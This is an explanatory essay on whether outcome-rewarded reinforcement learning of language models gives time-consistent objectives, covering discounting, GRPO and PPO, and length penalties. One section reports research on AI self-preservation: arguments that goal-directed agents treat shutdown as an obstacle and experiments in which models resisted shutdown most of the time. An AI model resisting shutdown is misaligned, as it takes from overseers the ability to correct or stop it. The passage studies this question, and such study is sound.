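# Time consistency in outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning of language models: which failures apply

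## What time inconsistency is and how language models are trained on outcomes

A decision-maker is time-inconsistent when the plan it judges best at the start is no longer the plan it judges best partway through, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between. In the textbook example, many people would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 dollars in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they take 100 dollars today over 110 dollars tomorrow. This change in how they rank the same two options is called a preference reversal. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, take the example from work by the psychologists Green, Fristoe and Myerson.

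Economists have studied such reversals since the 1950s. The question now arises in machine learning too, because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, often a long one, and receives a score at the end. An algorithm then makes whatever led to high scores more likely. The goal implicit in this procedure may not stay the same from the first word of an answer to the last. Training runs contain discounts, penalties, length limits and memory limits, and any of these could in principle make the continuation that looks best midway through an answer differ from the one that looked best at the start.

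### The criterion for time consistency

An objective is time-consistent if it ranks the remaining options the same way part-way through as it does at the start. Changing a plan because of new information is not time inconsistency. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person free to reconsider a spending plan would keep to it even if all his expectations came true, and concluded that in general he would not.

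Lattimore and Hutter turn this into a condition that anyone can check. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that an agent standing at time $k$ gives to a reward arriving at time $t$. From time $k$, a stream of rewards is worth the sum of $d_t^k r_t$ over all $t$ from $k$ onwards. The weights are time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the best plan worked out with an earlier set of weights prescribes the same action in each later situation as the best plan worked out afresh on arrival. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when, for each $k$, there is a constant $\alpha_k$ such that

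$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

In words, the weights used at time $k$ must be a constant multiple of those used at time 1. This condition is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so their order cannot change. To see that it is also necessary, suppose the agent's only choice is between a reward $r_1$ at one date and a reward $r_2$ at a later date, with the rewards set so that the agent is indifferent at time 1. A consistent agent must still be indifferent at time $k$, so the ratio of the two weights must be the same at both times. Repeating the argument for successive pairs of dates gives one constant for all of them.

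The dollar example fails this test under hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human choice. Suppose a reward $n$ days away has weight $1/(1+n)$. From day 0, the 110 dollars are worth about 3.44 (110/32) and the 100 dollars about 3.23 (100/31). From day 30, they are worth 55 and 100. The weight on the later payment has dropped from 31/32 of the weight on the earlier one to half of it, so multiplying the old weights by a single constant cannot give the new ones.

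Strotz's best-known result follows in two lines. Suppose the weight depends on delay alone, so that a reward three days off counts for the same whatever today's date is. Then the agent at time 2 gives time $t+1$ the weight that the agent at time 1 gave to time $t$, that is, $d_{t+1}^2 = d_t^1$. The criterion also requires $d_{t+1}^2 = \alpha_2 d_{t+1}^1$. Put together, these give

$$\frac{d_{t+1}^1}{d_t^1} = \frac{1}{\alpha_2},$$

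which is the same number for every $t$. Each further step of delay therefore multiplies the weight by one fixed factor, the discount factor $\gamma$, and a reward $n$ steps away has weight $\gamma^n$. Exponential discounting is the only consistent discounting that depends on delay alone (with no discounting, $\gamma = 1$, as a special case). Strotz, who worked in continuous time, called this the "harmony case" and explained it with dates: the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

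Weights tied to calendar dates are less restricted. They pass the test whatever their shape, so long as the agent keeps the same weight for each date as time passes. Strotz's example is champagne on his birthday, which may deserve a special weight because of the date and not because of its distance from today. A fixed lifetime also passes, because the agent counts every reward up to an end point that does not move, and nothing after it. A constant horizon fails. The agent counts only rewards within a fixed distance of the present, so the window moves forward with time. A reward that had zero weight yesterday can have full weight today, and no constant multiple of zero is one. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give their agents a fixed lifetime for this reason.

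Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that shows how badly planning with a moving window can turn out. At each step the agent can either move on or collect a reward, which it can do only once. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent counts only rewards at the present step and the next one. At step one it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and moves on, intending to collect there. At step two it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at the next step, and moves on again. It does this forever and receives nothing. An exponential discounter would stop at a definite step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for illustration, the rewards at the first four steps, discounted from the start, are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it plans to collect at step three and does. An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps waits until the tenth and takes 10/11.

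This is a worst case, and inconsistency usually does less harm. Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have a constant horizon, and Lattimore and Hutter remark that they seldom suffer from it, presumably because few games offer a reward that keeps growing just out of reach. They also prove a continuity result, which bounds the agent's loss, as judged from the start, by roughly the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at successive times. Rounding errors in a consistent scheme therefore do little harm. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) tested ordinary tasks, comparing two hyperbolic discounters on 50 Atari video games. Both agents had access to the time step, but only one used it to keep its weights consistent. The consistent agent scored higher in 33 games, with a mean improvement of 15.73% and a median of 8.02%, and consistency brought no gain in the other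 17. Inconsistency therefore did moderate harm in this comparison, which used three training runs per game.

Time consistency can also fail for reasons other than discounting. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) starts from the standard objective, an expected sum of rewards plus a reward for the final state, which is consistent, and lists two changes that break it. One is to let the rewards depend on the time and state from which the agent evaluates them. The other is to add a term that is nonlinear in the expected final state, as when an investor wants a high average return but dislikes variance. The objective for a language model trained on a single final score is close to the standard one with only the final-state reward kept, and auditing a training run largely means looking for these kinds of changes.

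An inconsistent agent's behaviour depends on how it regards its own later choices. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit afterwards, with hyperbolic discount weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than staying at home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better. A resolute agent keeps to its initial judgement, so it buys the membership and exercises. A naive agent re-evaluates the plan at each step but doesn't expect to, so it buys the membership and then goes home, which is the worst of the three outcomes. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never buys. Skalse and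 Abate show that all these agents behave alike under exponential discounting, because their later judgements agree with their earlier ones.

### Training on outcomes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to each possible next token given the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything written so far. One token is drawn according to these probabilities and added to the prefix, and the process repeats. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The prefix is the state, each token is an action, and an episode runs from the prompt until the score is given.

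An outcome reward is a single score for the whole episode. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a set-up in which a verifier compares the model's answer with a reference answer and returns 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 if not. Individual tokens receive no separate reward, so the algorithm has to decide how to assign credit among them. A solution of eight hundred tokens may contain one decisive step, several idle ones and a mistake that the model later corrected. Algorithms compute an advantage for each token, which is an estimate of how much better the result was than expected. They then raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower the probability of the others.

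PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. It usually gets its advantages from a critic, a second learned model that estimates the value of a prefix. If the critic puts the chance of success at 0.4 before a line of working and at 0.6 after it, that line gets credit for roughly the difference. The policy then changes so as to increase

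$$\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\min\!\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\right],$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$ and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the text. The clip removes the incentive to move far in one update. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good token that had probability 0.50 brings no further gain once it has reached 0.60. On seven robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with none, the negative figure being due to a collapse on one task.

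For language models the critic is expensive. It is typically about as large as the policy itself, and it has to learn the value of every prefix from a score that appears only after the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced an alternative without a critic, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The old policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, each response gets its reward $R_i$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

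$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, whether it is part of a decisive step or an irrelevant remark. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update, and both algorithms commonly include a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting from a frozen reference policy.

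GRPO computes a response's advantage only by comparing it with other responses to the same question, so it tends to need many responses per question, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. DeepSeek soon extended the method from mathematics to a large general model, using the same group formula, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

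### Why the question matters

An agent that expects its later choices to depart from its present plan has a reason to bind its later self. Strotz called this precommitment and noted that people pay for it. He took his own salary in twelve instalments, although taking it in nine would have earned him interest. An artificial agent with an inconsistent objective and enough foresight would have the same reason to close off its own options. A consistent agent doesn't need to bind its later self, but other people may obstruct its plan, which is why shutdown is a worry. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that success on long tasks in a surprising world takes a system that keeps returning to some target whatever gets in its way, and that to such a system an attempt to switch it off is "just another obstacle". Elliott Thornley makes a more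 formal argument, a theorem that Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. It concerns an agent that can affect whether someone presses its off button. If the agent satisfies six conditions and prefers what it expects to follow when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably prevent the pressing. One condition is backward induction, which means that the agent predicts its own later choices and takes them into account when deciding now. This requires foresight but is weaker than time consistency, since the sophisticated agent at the gym also reasons backwards and its preferences still reverse. Soares's argument depends more on stability over time.

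Thorstad doubts that such arguments yet show that an agent would be hard to shut down in a catastrophe, where shutdown would matter most. Staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respect for what people want. The experimental evidence is also limited. Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models, partway through a series of mathematics problems, that requesting the next problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively, and in a follow-up by DeepMind researchers on three leading models, resistance disappeared once the instructions explained how to comply. Steven Byrnes, reviewing Soares's essay, grants that long-range competence and goal pursuit go together, but adds that a system can also want to act with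 integrity, strongly enough for that desire to prevail. Thornley's own later proposal is to build agents that compare only histories of equal length, so that they have no reason to sacrifice anything to prolong one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this can reduce performance and does not guarantee that the agent accepts correction. Time consistency doesn't settle these disputes, because it bears on only one premise, that training favours plans which hold from beginning to end. It bears on that premise only within an episode, so a model can still pursue different targets under different prompts.

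### Four verdicts

A component of a training run can leave time consistency intact, change the goal but keep it consistent, break consistency, or only add estimation error. The growing reward that Lattimore and Hutter's agent never collected can illustrate all four effects. Suppose the designer wants the largest reward available within ten steps.

- **Consistent.** The agent with a ten-step lifetime plans from the outset to take 10/11 at the last step, and at every step on the way it still agrees.
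- **Consistent with a changed goal.** The agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ plans to take 3/4 at step three and takes it. It never revises its plan, but the plan serves a preference for early rewards that the designer did not have.
- **Inconsistent.** The agent with the two-step window means to collect at the next step, every time, and never does.
- **Estimation error only.** An agent with the ten-step lifetime wrongly believes that rewards shrink after step four, and stops there. Its objective is the same at every step; its information is bad.

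The last two can look alike from outside, since in both cases the agent ends up with less than it could have had. Unlimited data and exact computation would correct only the mistaken agent, which would learn the true rewards and wait for step ten. The agent with the moving window would keep postponing even though it knew every reward perfectly.

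## The ideal case: full history, one final reward, no discount

A training run is simplest to audit when the model sees everything written so far and receives a single, undiscounted score at the end. Such a run is time-consistent, and the proof takes only a few lines. Because the proof assumes so little, the result constrains the model's behaviour very little.

### The run as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes its problems as Markov decision processes. A process of this kind has states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a reward for each action, and the current state and action must be enough to fix the odds of what comes next. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the version that fits outcome rewards. With prefixes as states, beginning with the prompt $x$, and tokens as actions, the rest of the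 process is as follows:

- The transition appends the chosen token to the prefix.
- The reward is zero for every token except the end-of-sequence token, which brings the score $R$ of the finished text.
- The discount factor is 1.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that appending a token is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. Leaving out the discount is safe because episodes end. Han and Hu assume that generation stops with probability one, and in practice a maximum length guarantees this. The set-up is also close to what researchers use. For example, *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) adopts the same states, transitions and discount factor.

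Neither a deadline nor a reward that arrives only on the last token causes time inconsistency here. With a deadline, the best action can depend on how much time is left, so an agent normally needs a clock. Here the length of the prefix shows how many steps have passed, a point *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) makes when deriving Bellman equations for language models. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) calls placing the whole reward on the last token the "zero-reward assumption" and describes it as unnatural, because a reader grasps the core of an answer well before its last word. If some of the reward arrived earlier, all continuations of a given prefix would share the amount already received, so without a discount their order would stay the same.

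### Why a best completion stays best

Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest score reachable from prefix $s$. If $s$ is already a finished text, $V^*(s) = R(s)$. Otherwise every completion of $s$ begins with some next token $a$, so the completions fall into groups, one for each token. The group for $a$ contains exactly the completions of the longer prefix $sa$, and its best score is $V^*(sa)$. The best score overall is the best of these group maxima:

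$$V^*(s) = \max_a V^*(sa).$$

A best completion $y^*$ of the prompt stays best at every prefix along it. If another completion $z$ of one of these prefixes scored higher, $z$ would also be a completion of the prompt, so $y^*$ would not have been best at the start.

Time consistency asks for more than this, because the objective has to rank all the remaining options the same way, including inferior ones and ones that involve chance. Take two policies that agree everywhere except after prefix $s$, where one continues with $\sigma$ and the other with $\rho$. Both reach $s$ with the same probability $p$. Their expected scores from the prompt therefore differ by

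$$V^{\sigma}(x) - V^{\rho}(x) = p\,\big[V^{\sigma}(s) - V^{\rho}(s)\big].$$

If $s$ is reachable, $p$ is positive, so the two differences have the same sign. The continuation that is better when evaluated at $s$ is therefore also better when evaluated from the prompt. The factor $p$ plays the same role as the constant $\alpha_k$ in Lattimore and Hutter's criterion. It shrinks the difference but cannot change its sign.

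In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) reaches the same conclusion from axioms. One of Pitis's seven conditions on rational planning is dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank two plans the same way before and after the action that leads to them. Undiscounted processes whose episodes end satisfy all seven conditions.

### How the expected score moves along a response

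Training algorithms rarely know the best reachable score. They work with $V^\pi(s)$, the expected final score when the current policy $\pi$ writes the rest. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proves that the value of a prefix in this kind of process is just this conditional expectation, and with a score of 1 or 0 it is the probability of success. Averaging over the next token gives

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, V^\pi(sa).$$

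This is Bellman consistency with intermediate rewards of zero. The values form a martingale, meaning that the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the present one. So the advantage of the next token averages zero under the policy that generates it, which *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states as a lemma.

A small made-up tree illustrates both equations. A response has three tokens, each either *a* or *b*, and its score is the share of five tests that the resulting program passes. The eight responses score as follows: *aaa* 0.8, *aab* 0.6, *aba* 0.6, *abb* 0.4, *baa* 1, *bab* 0, *bba* 0.2 and *bbb* 0. The policy picks *a* or *b* with equal probability at every token.

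| Prefix | Expected score under the coin-toss policy | Best reachable score |
|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | 0.45 | 1 |
| *a* | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| *b* | 0.3 | 1 |
| *aa* | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| *ab* | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| *ba* | 0.5 | 1 |
| *bb* | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each expected score is the mean of the two values one token later, and each best reachable score is the larger of the two. Along the best response, *baa*, the best reachable score stays at 1, while the expected score falls from 0.45 to 0.3, then rises to 0.5 and 1. These changes reflect how the response is turning out and don't alter the ranking of the remaining options.

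The response *bab* fails every test, but its second token raised the expected score from 0.3 to 0.5, and its third token lowered it. *TPPO* (2026) observes that all prefixes of a response share the same final score but do not necessarily have the same value. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that drops a hammer and keeps trying to pick it up until time runs out. The episode fails, though some of the recovery attempts may well have improved the chance of success.

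The tree also contains what can look like a preference reversal. Under the coin-toss policy, *a* is the better first token (0.6 against 0.3), although the best response begins with *b*. Suppose training makes the policy more likely to write *a* at each later step. Once that probability passes about 0.84, *b* becomes the better first token. This happens because the policy has become more likely to follow *b* with *aa*. "*b*, then coin tosses" and "*b*, then *aa*" are different plans, and the objective's ranking of them stays the same throughout the episode.

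### Random tool results

Many models now call tools in the middle of an episode: they run code, search the web or read files. The output enters the prefix, and the model doesn't choose it. When the next piece of text $o$ comes from a tool, the equation for the best value takes an average in place of a maximum:

$$V^*(s) = \sum_o P(o \mid s)\, V^*(so).$$

The comparison of two policies still holds when $p$ includes the tool's probabilities. Clavier and colleagues also remark that their results generally hold for random transitions. The martingale property shown by Zhao and colleagues extends to a robot acting in its surroundings, provided that the value depends on the complete history, including the remaining time budget, and that the surroundings do not themselves depend on the policy's parameters.

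Randomness does make it easier to mistake learning for inconsistency. Suppose a model has written a program and runs some tests, which pass with probability 0.6. Submitting the program succeeds 90% of the time after a pass and 10% after a failure, while rewriting it succeeds 50% of the time in either case. Before the tests, "submit regardless" is worth 0.58 and "rewrite regardless" 0.50, but after a failure, rewriting is better. The model's preferences haven't reversed, because the best plan before the tests was already "submit after a pass, rewrite after a failure", worth 0.74. Pitis's axiom allows for such cases because it requires preferences to agree before and after an action, but not before and after the random result is known.

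Tools can also have hidden parts, such as a file that the model has not opened. The AI Alignment Forum essay *a simple toy coherence theorem*, which covers decisions whose value lies only in the final state, warns that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys" its proof. The agent in that essay has no memory apart from the state. A model with its full prefix keeps every observation it has made, so the expected final score given those observations is well defined, which is all the argument needs. If earlier context is summarized, the model may lose some of those observations, and the argument may no longer hold.

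### Why the result is nearly trivial

The proof uses no property of $R$, so the objective is time-consistent whether the score rewards correct answers, rhymes, or a particular number of commas.

Any deterministic policy that always finishes its text, however aimless the text, is the consistent optimum of some final reward. One such reward gives each finished text the score $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ counts the tokens at which the text departs from the policy. From any prefix, following the policy adds no departures and any other token adds at least one, so the policy is optimal from every prefix. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same observation about utility functions: whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that ranks that history first. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises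 the argument of Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that maximising a utility function does not imply having goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but holds that it overlooks a real connection between maximising a utility function and having goals.

The toy theorem shows how consistency could rule out a policy. Suppose two different states can each lead to either A or B at the next step, and a policy moves to A from one and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, A and B must be equally valuable. With enough such conflicts, the policy is optimal only if every final state has the same value, which means the agent has no preference among them. One example is a policy that always stays where it is in a world where every state can reach every other. Prefixes never produce such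 a conflict, because two different prefixes of the same length cannot become the same text. The essay's condition that value depend only on the final state also rules nothing out here, since the final text records every step that led to it.

In practice, the reward often depends on less than the full history. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) describes the common case, in which the verifier checks only the solution at the end of the text. Two different derivations can then leave the model with the same choice, "12" or "15", and the derivation does not affect the score. If only one answer is right, a policy that answers 12 after one derivation and 15 after the other cannot be optimal in both cases. The objective does constrain behaviour here, but because of what the verifier checks. Time consistency alone therefore gives little support to Soares's argument that competence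 on long tasks brings stable goals. The argument also needs a premise about what the reward depends on.

A small state can also make a reasonable set of preferences impossible to represent. In an example from Pitis, an agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can step down one level at a time but never climb. Its designer assigns a utility of 50 to staying on the high path, 0 to staying on the middle path and 100 to staying on the low path. Going from the high path to the low one has a utility of 70 if the agent goes down at once and 60 if it waits one step first. From the middle path, the corresponding utilities are 80 and 70.

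Suppose the state records only which path the agent is on, and the discount factor is 0.9. The reward for one more step must then be $60 - 0.9 \times 70 = -3$ on the high path and $70 - 0.9 \times 80 = -2$ on the middle path. If the agent stays on one path forever, its discounted rewards add up to −30 on the high path and −20 on the middle path. The designer preferred the high path, but these totals rank the middle path higher. Pitis proves that the order is wrong for every discount factor below 1.

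The mismatch here is between the designer's ranking and the process's ranking, and neither has changed over time. It affects only inferior routes, because Pitis proves that some reward function always gets the values of the optimal policy right. This helps a learner only a little, since it spends most of its training among inferior policies. Pitis offers two extensions. The first lets the discount vary with state and action, which is enough for the cliff. The second, for preferences that depend on the past, builds states out of histories and treats two histories as the same state only if they end in the same place and lead to the same ranking of all future plans. When the state is a language model's prefix, no histories are merged. If the walk had a fixed length and the state recorded the whole route, the designer could represent any ranking of routes by attaching one final reward to each.

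### One action or many

One can also treat the whole response as a single action. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents both formulations. In the response-level version, the state is the prompt, the action is the complete response, and the episode ends after one step. This is a contextual bandit, a problem with one choice per situation. *From r to Q* (2024) switches between the two notations for the same model. Han and Hu show that the expected reward is identical in both formulations, since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Time consistency holds trivially in the response-level version because there is no later moment at which a ranking could change.

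Samineni and colleagues use the equivalence to criticize this kind of reinforcement learning. They argue that writing tokens only assembles one large action, and that the training is close to supervised training on the model's own filtered answers. In their experiments on two sets of problems, GSM8K and Countdown, filtered training on both correct and incorrect answers performed comparably to GRPO. But their argument assumes both that the state is a string of past actions and that the algorithm spreads credit evenly over all tokens. Only the first assumption concerns the objective, and the second is true of GRPO but not of PPO with a critic.

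Two algorithms with the same objective can still learn differently. He and colleagues prove that a response-level score gives an unbiased estimate of the token-level gradient, the direction in which training should move the parameters. Anything a token cannot affect, such as reward earned before it, adds a term that averages to zero. The estimate can still be noisy, and assigning credit more finely may reduce the noise. Zhao and colleagues tested finer credit on seven simulated robot tasks by removing the penalty on whatever followed the last unrecovered error, and the average success rate was higher than with standard GRPO.

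The response-level view also fails when the model uses tools, because the model does not choose the tools' output. The single action would have to be a plan for what to write after every possible output. The token-level view is the useful one for an audit anyway, because discounts, length caps and summaries all act within the episode.

### The objective, its optimum and the trained network

A time-consistent objective does not by itself make the best policy or the trained model time-consistent. The proof directly supports the claim about the objective. It also supports the claim about the best policy, but with the proviso that a policy can be optimal from the prompt and still behave badly at prefixes it never reaches. In the three-token tree, a policy that always writes *baa* scores 1, whatever it would have written after an initial *a*. A policy that picks a best token at every prefix avoids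 this problem.

The proof does not cover the network. Training stops after a finite number of samples, and the algorithm may not optimize the objective directly. Han and Hu point out that PPO and related methods optimize a substitute objective, in which the prefixes come from the old policy and only the next token comes from the new one. The gradient of this substitute generally differs from the gradient of the true objective.

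Even a network with a near-optimal average score can act badly after a rare prefix. Suppose its expected score from the prompt is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, and it reaches some prefix with probability $p$. Fixing its behaviour after that prefix would raise the overall score by $p$ times the local shortfall, and this gain cannot exceed $\epsilon$, so the local shortfall can be as large as $\epsilon/p$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $p = 0.02$, the network's chance of success from that prefix could be 50 percentage points below the best possible. The objective ranks the options at that prefix exactly as it did at the start, so this is a learning error, though to an observer the network might seem to have abandoned its plan midway.

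## Discount factors and length penalties

In the ideal run, a correct answer earns the same score whether it takes a hundred tokens or ten thousand. Many developers change this because long answers are slow and expensive. The next step is therefore to check every place where delay or length changes the weight of the reward, such as a discount factor, a per-token penalty, a score that shrinks as the text grows, or a limit on how many future steps count toward the return. Caps on episode length and averaging the loss over tokens also make length matter, but they raise separate problems.

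### One choice under three discount rules

Suppose a model has written 5,000 tokens and reaches a branch. It can finish in 100 more tokens with a 0.6 chance of success, or check its work and finish in 1,000 more with a 0.9 chance. The table gives the value of each route from the first token and from the branch. The hyperbolic rule weights a reward $n$ tokens away by $1/(1+0.001n)$.

| Rule | Short route, from the start | Long route, from the start | Short route, from the branch | Long route, from the branch |
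|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| $\gamma = 0.9995$ | 0.0468 | 0.0448 | 0.571 | 0.546 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.098 | 0.129 | 0.545 | 0.450 |

Without a discount, the long route has the higher value from both the start and the branch. With $\gamma = 0.9995$, the short route has the higher value from both. Moving from the start to the branch multiplies both discounted values by the same factor, about 12, so their order cannot change. But the discount changes the goal. A designer who wanted as many correct answers as possible now has a model that should give up 30 percentage points of accuracy to save 900 tokens. The break-even discount factor is about 0.99955, so a difference in the fifth decimal place is enough to change which route is better.

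Of the three rules, only the hyperbolic one is time-inconsistent. It assigns the long route a higher value when evaluated from the start, but the ranking reverses 700 tokens before the branch, and the short route has the higher value from then on. A model that planned to check its work would assign a higher value to skipping the check when it reached the branch.

The reversal depends on the two routes having different lengths. Suppose every episode lasts exactly $N$ tokens, and let $w(n)$ be any positive weight for a reward $n$ tokens away. At token $t$, each option is worth $w(N-t)$ times its expected score. This factor is the same for every option, so the options always rank as they would without discounting, even if the weights are hyperbolic. Hyperbolic weights still fail Lattimore and Hutter's criterion because it covers every possible environment, including those where rewards can arrive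 at different times.

### Length penalties as final rewards

The reversal disappears if the trainer measures delay from the start of the episode instead of from the present. Suppose the trainer multiplies the final score by $1/(1+0.001L)$, where $L$ is the length of the whole finished text. This is the same hyperbola as before, but $L$ includes the tokens already written. At the branch, the short route is worth 0.6/6.1, or 0.098, and the long one 0.9/7, or 0.129, the same as at the start. The score is a function of the finished text, and the proof for the ideal case covers every such function.

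Subtracting a length penalty also keeps preferences time-consistent. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.0004. Counting only future tokens, the short route at the branch is worth 0.56 and the long one 0.50. Counting the tokens already generated subtracts another 2 from both, so the short route is still better. A penalty that starts only above some length, or grows with the square of the length, is also time-consistent. The penalty for the next token then varies with its position, which can look like a change in preferences, but the whole schedule is fixed from the start. The penalty must be a fixed function of the text, which excludes penalties that depend on the lengths of the model's other answers.

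A length penalty lowers the return of a failed attempt as the attempt gets longer, whereas a discount leaves it at zero. Suppose a model has a 0.05 chance of earning a reward of 1 if it works for another 1,000 tokens. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9995$, continuing has an expected return of 0.03 and giving up has a return of zero, so the model should continue. With a length penalty of 0.0004 per token instead, continuing has an expected return of −0.35, so the model should stop at once. Both objectives are time-consistent, but the penalty encourages the model to abandon hard problems.

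### Discounting only the reasoning

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, put the discount inside the final score. Their reward for a response is

$$R = \gamma^{K} r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}},$$

where $K$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning part. The discount applies to the reward for correctness and not to the reward for putting the answer in the right format. Tokens in the final answer don't count towards $K$. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.5 to 1 percent, because the model sometimes dropped tags that the verifier needed, or left zeros off long integers.

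Since $K$ is a property of the finished text, this reward is consistent. The open question is whether the changed goal costs accuracy, and Ayoub and colleagues answer it with an idea from the mathematician David Blackwell. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Let $p(\pi)$ be a policy's chance of success and $L(\pi)$ the average length of its successful episodes. With $\epsilon = 1-\gamma$, its discounted value is approximately

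$$J_\gamma(\pi) \approx p(\pi)\,\big[1 - \epsilon\,(L(\pi)-1)\big],$$

with an error of at most $\tfrac12(H-1)(H-2)\,\epsilon^2$, where $H$ is the maximum length. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, any difference in $p$ eventually outweighs any difference in length. So a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest success rate available and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful episodes. If there are finitely many policies, such a policy must exist. The difference in value between two policies is a polynomial in $\gamma$, so unless they are always equal it crosses zero only finitely often, and above the last crossing the order is settled.

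The theorem doesn't determine whether a particular discount factor is close enough to 1. In the example above, the threshold was 0.99955. If the long route succeeded with probability 0.61 instead of 0.9, the threshold would be 0.99998. Ayoub and colleagues derive a general bound, but it approaches 1 extremely fast as the number of states grows, and a language model has a state for every text it could write. In practice, they search for the lowest $\gamma$ that doesn't reduce training accuracy.

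In Ayoub and colleagues' experiments, discounting shortened responses with little or no loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B scored 91.07% with the discount and 91.06% without, while its average response shrank from 218 tokens to 170. On the harder MATH problems, it scored 64.55% with the discount and 64.80% without, and its average response shrank from 491 tokens to 385. Responses from Phi-4, a larger model, became about a third shorter on two competition sets, while its accuracy rose from 51% to 61% on one and fell from 36.9% to 35.7% on the other. The way they selected runs favours this result, because among the discounted runs that matched the undiscounted one in training, they reported the one with the shortest responses. When they varied $\gamma$ on a smaller model, stronger discounts kept shortening responses but could reduce accuracy.

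### Counting turns instead of tokens

When a model uses tools, the trainer can apply the discount once per turn instead of once per token. Both methods are time-consistent, because the tokens or turns already used contribute the same factor to every continuation. But a per-turn discount penalizes additional turns and not additional thinking within a turn, so the two methods can favor different routes. Suppose the 100-token route consists of three short turns with tool calls, and the 1,000-token route is one long turn of thinking. At 0.9995 per token, the short route is better. At 0.95 per turn, the long route is better, with a value of 0.86 compared with 0.51 for the short one.

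The same discount factor can also be mild when applied per turn and severe when applied per token. At 0.99 per turn, a reward 20 turns away keeps 82% of its weight, while at 0.99 per token, a reward 500 tokens away keeps less than 1%. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) applied the discount per token when they trained a small model with PPO on TextWorld, a text adventure game. In two runs that differed only in the discount, the model won 78% of test games with $\gamma = 1$ and 66% with $\gamma = 0.99$. This is only one pair of runs, but the drop is unsurprising when a reward's weight halves every 69 tokens.

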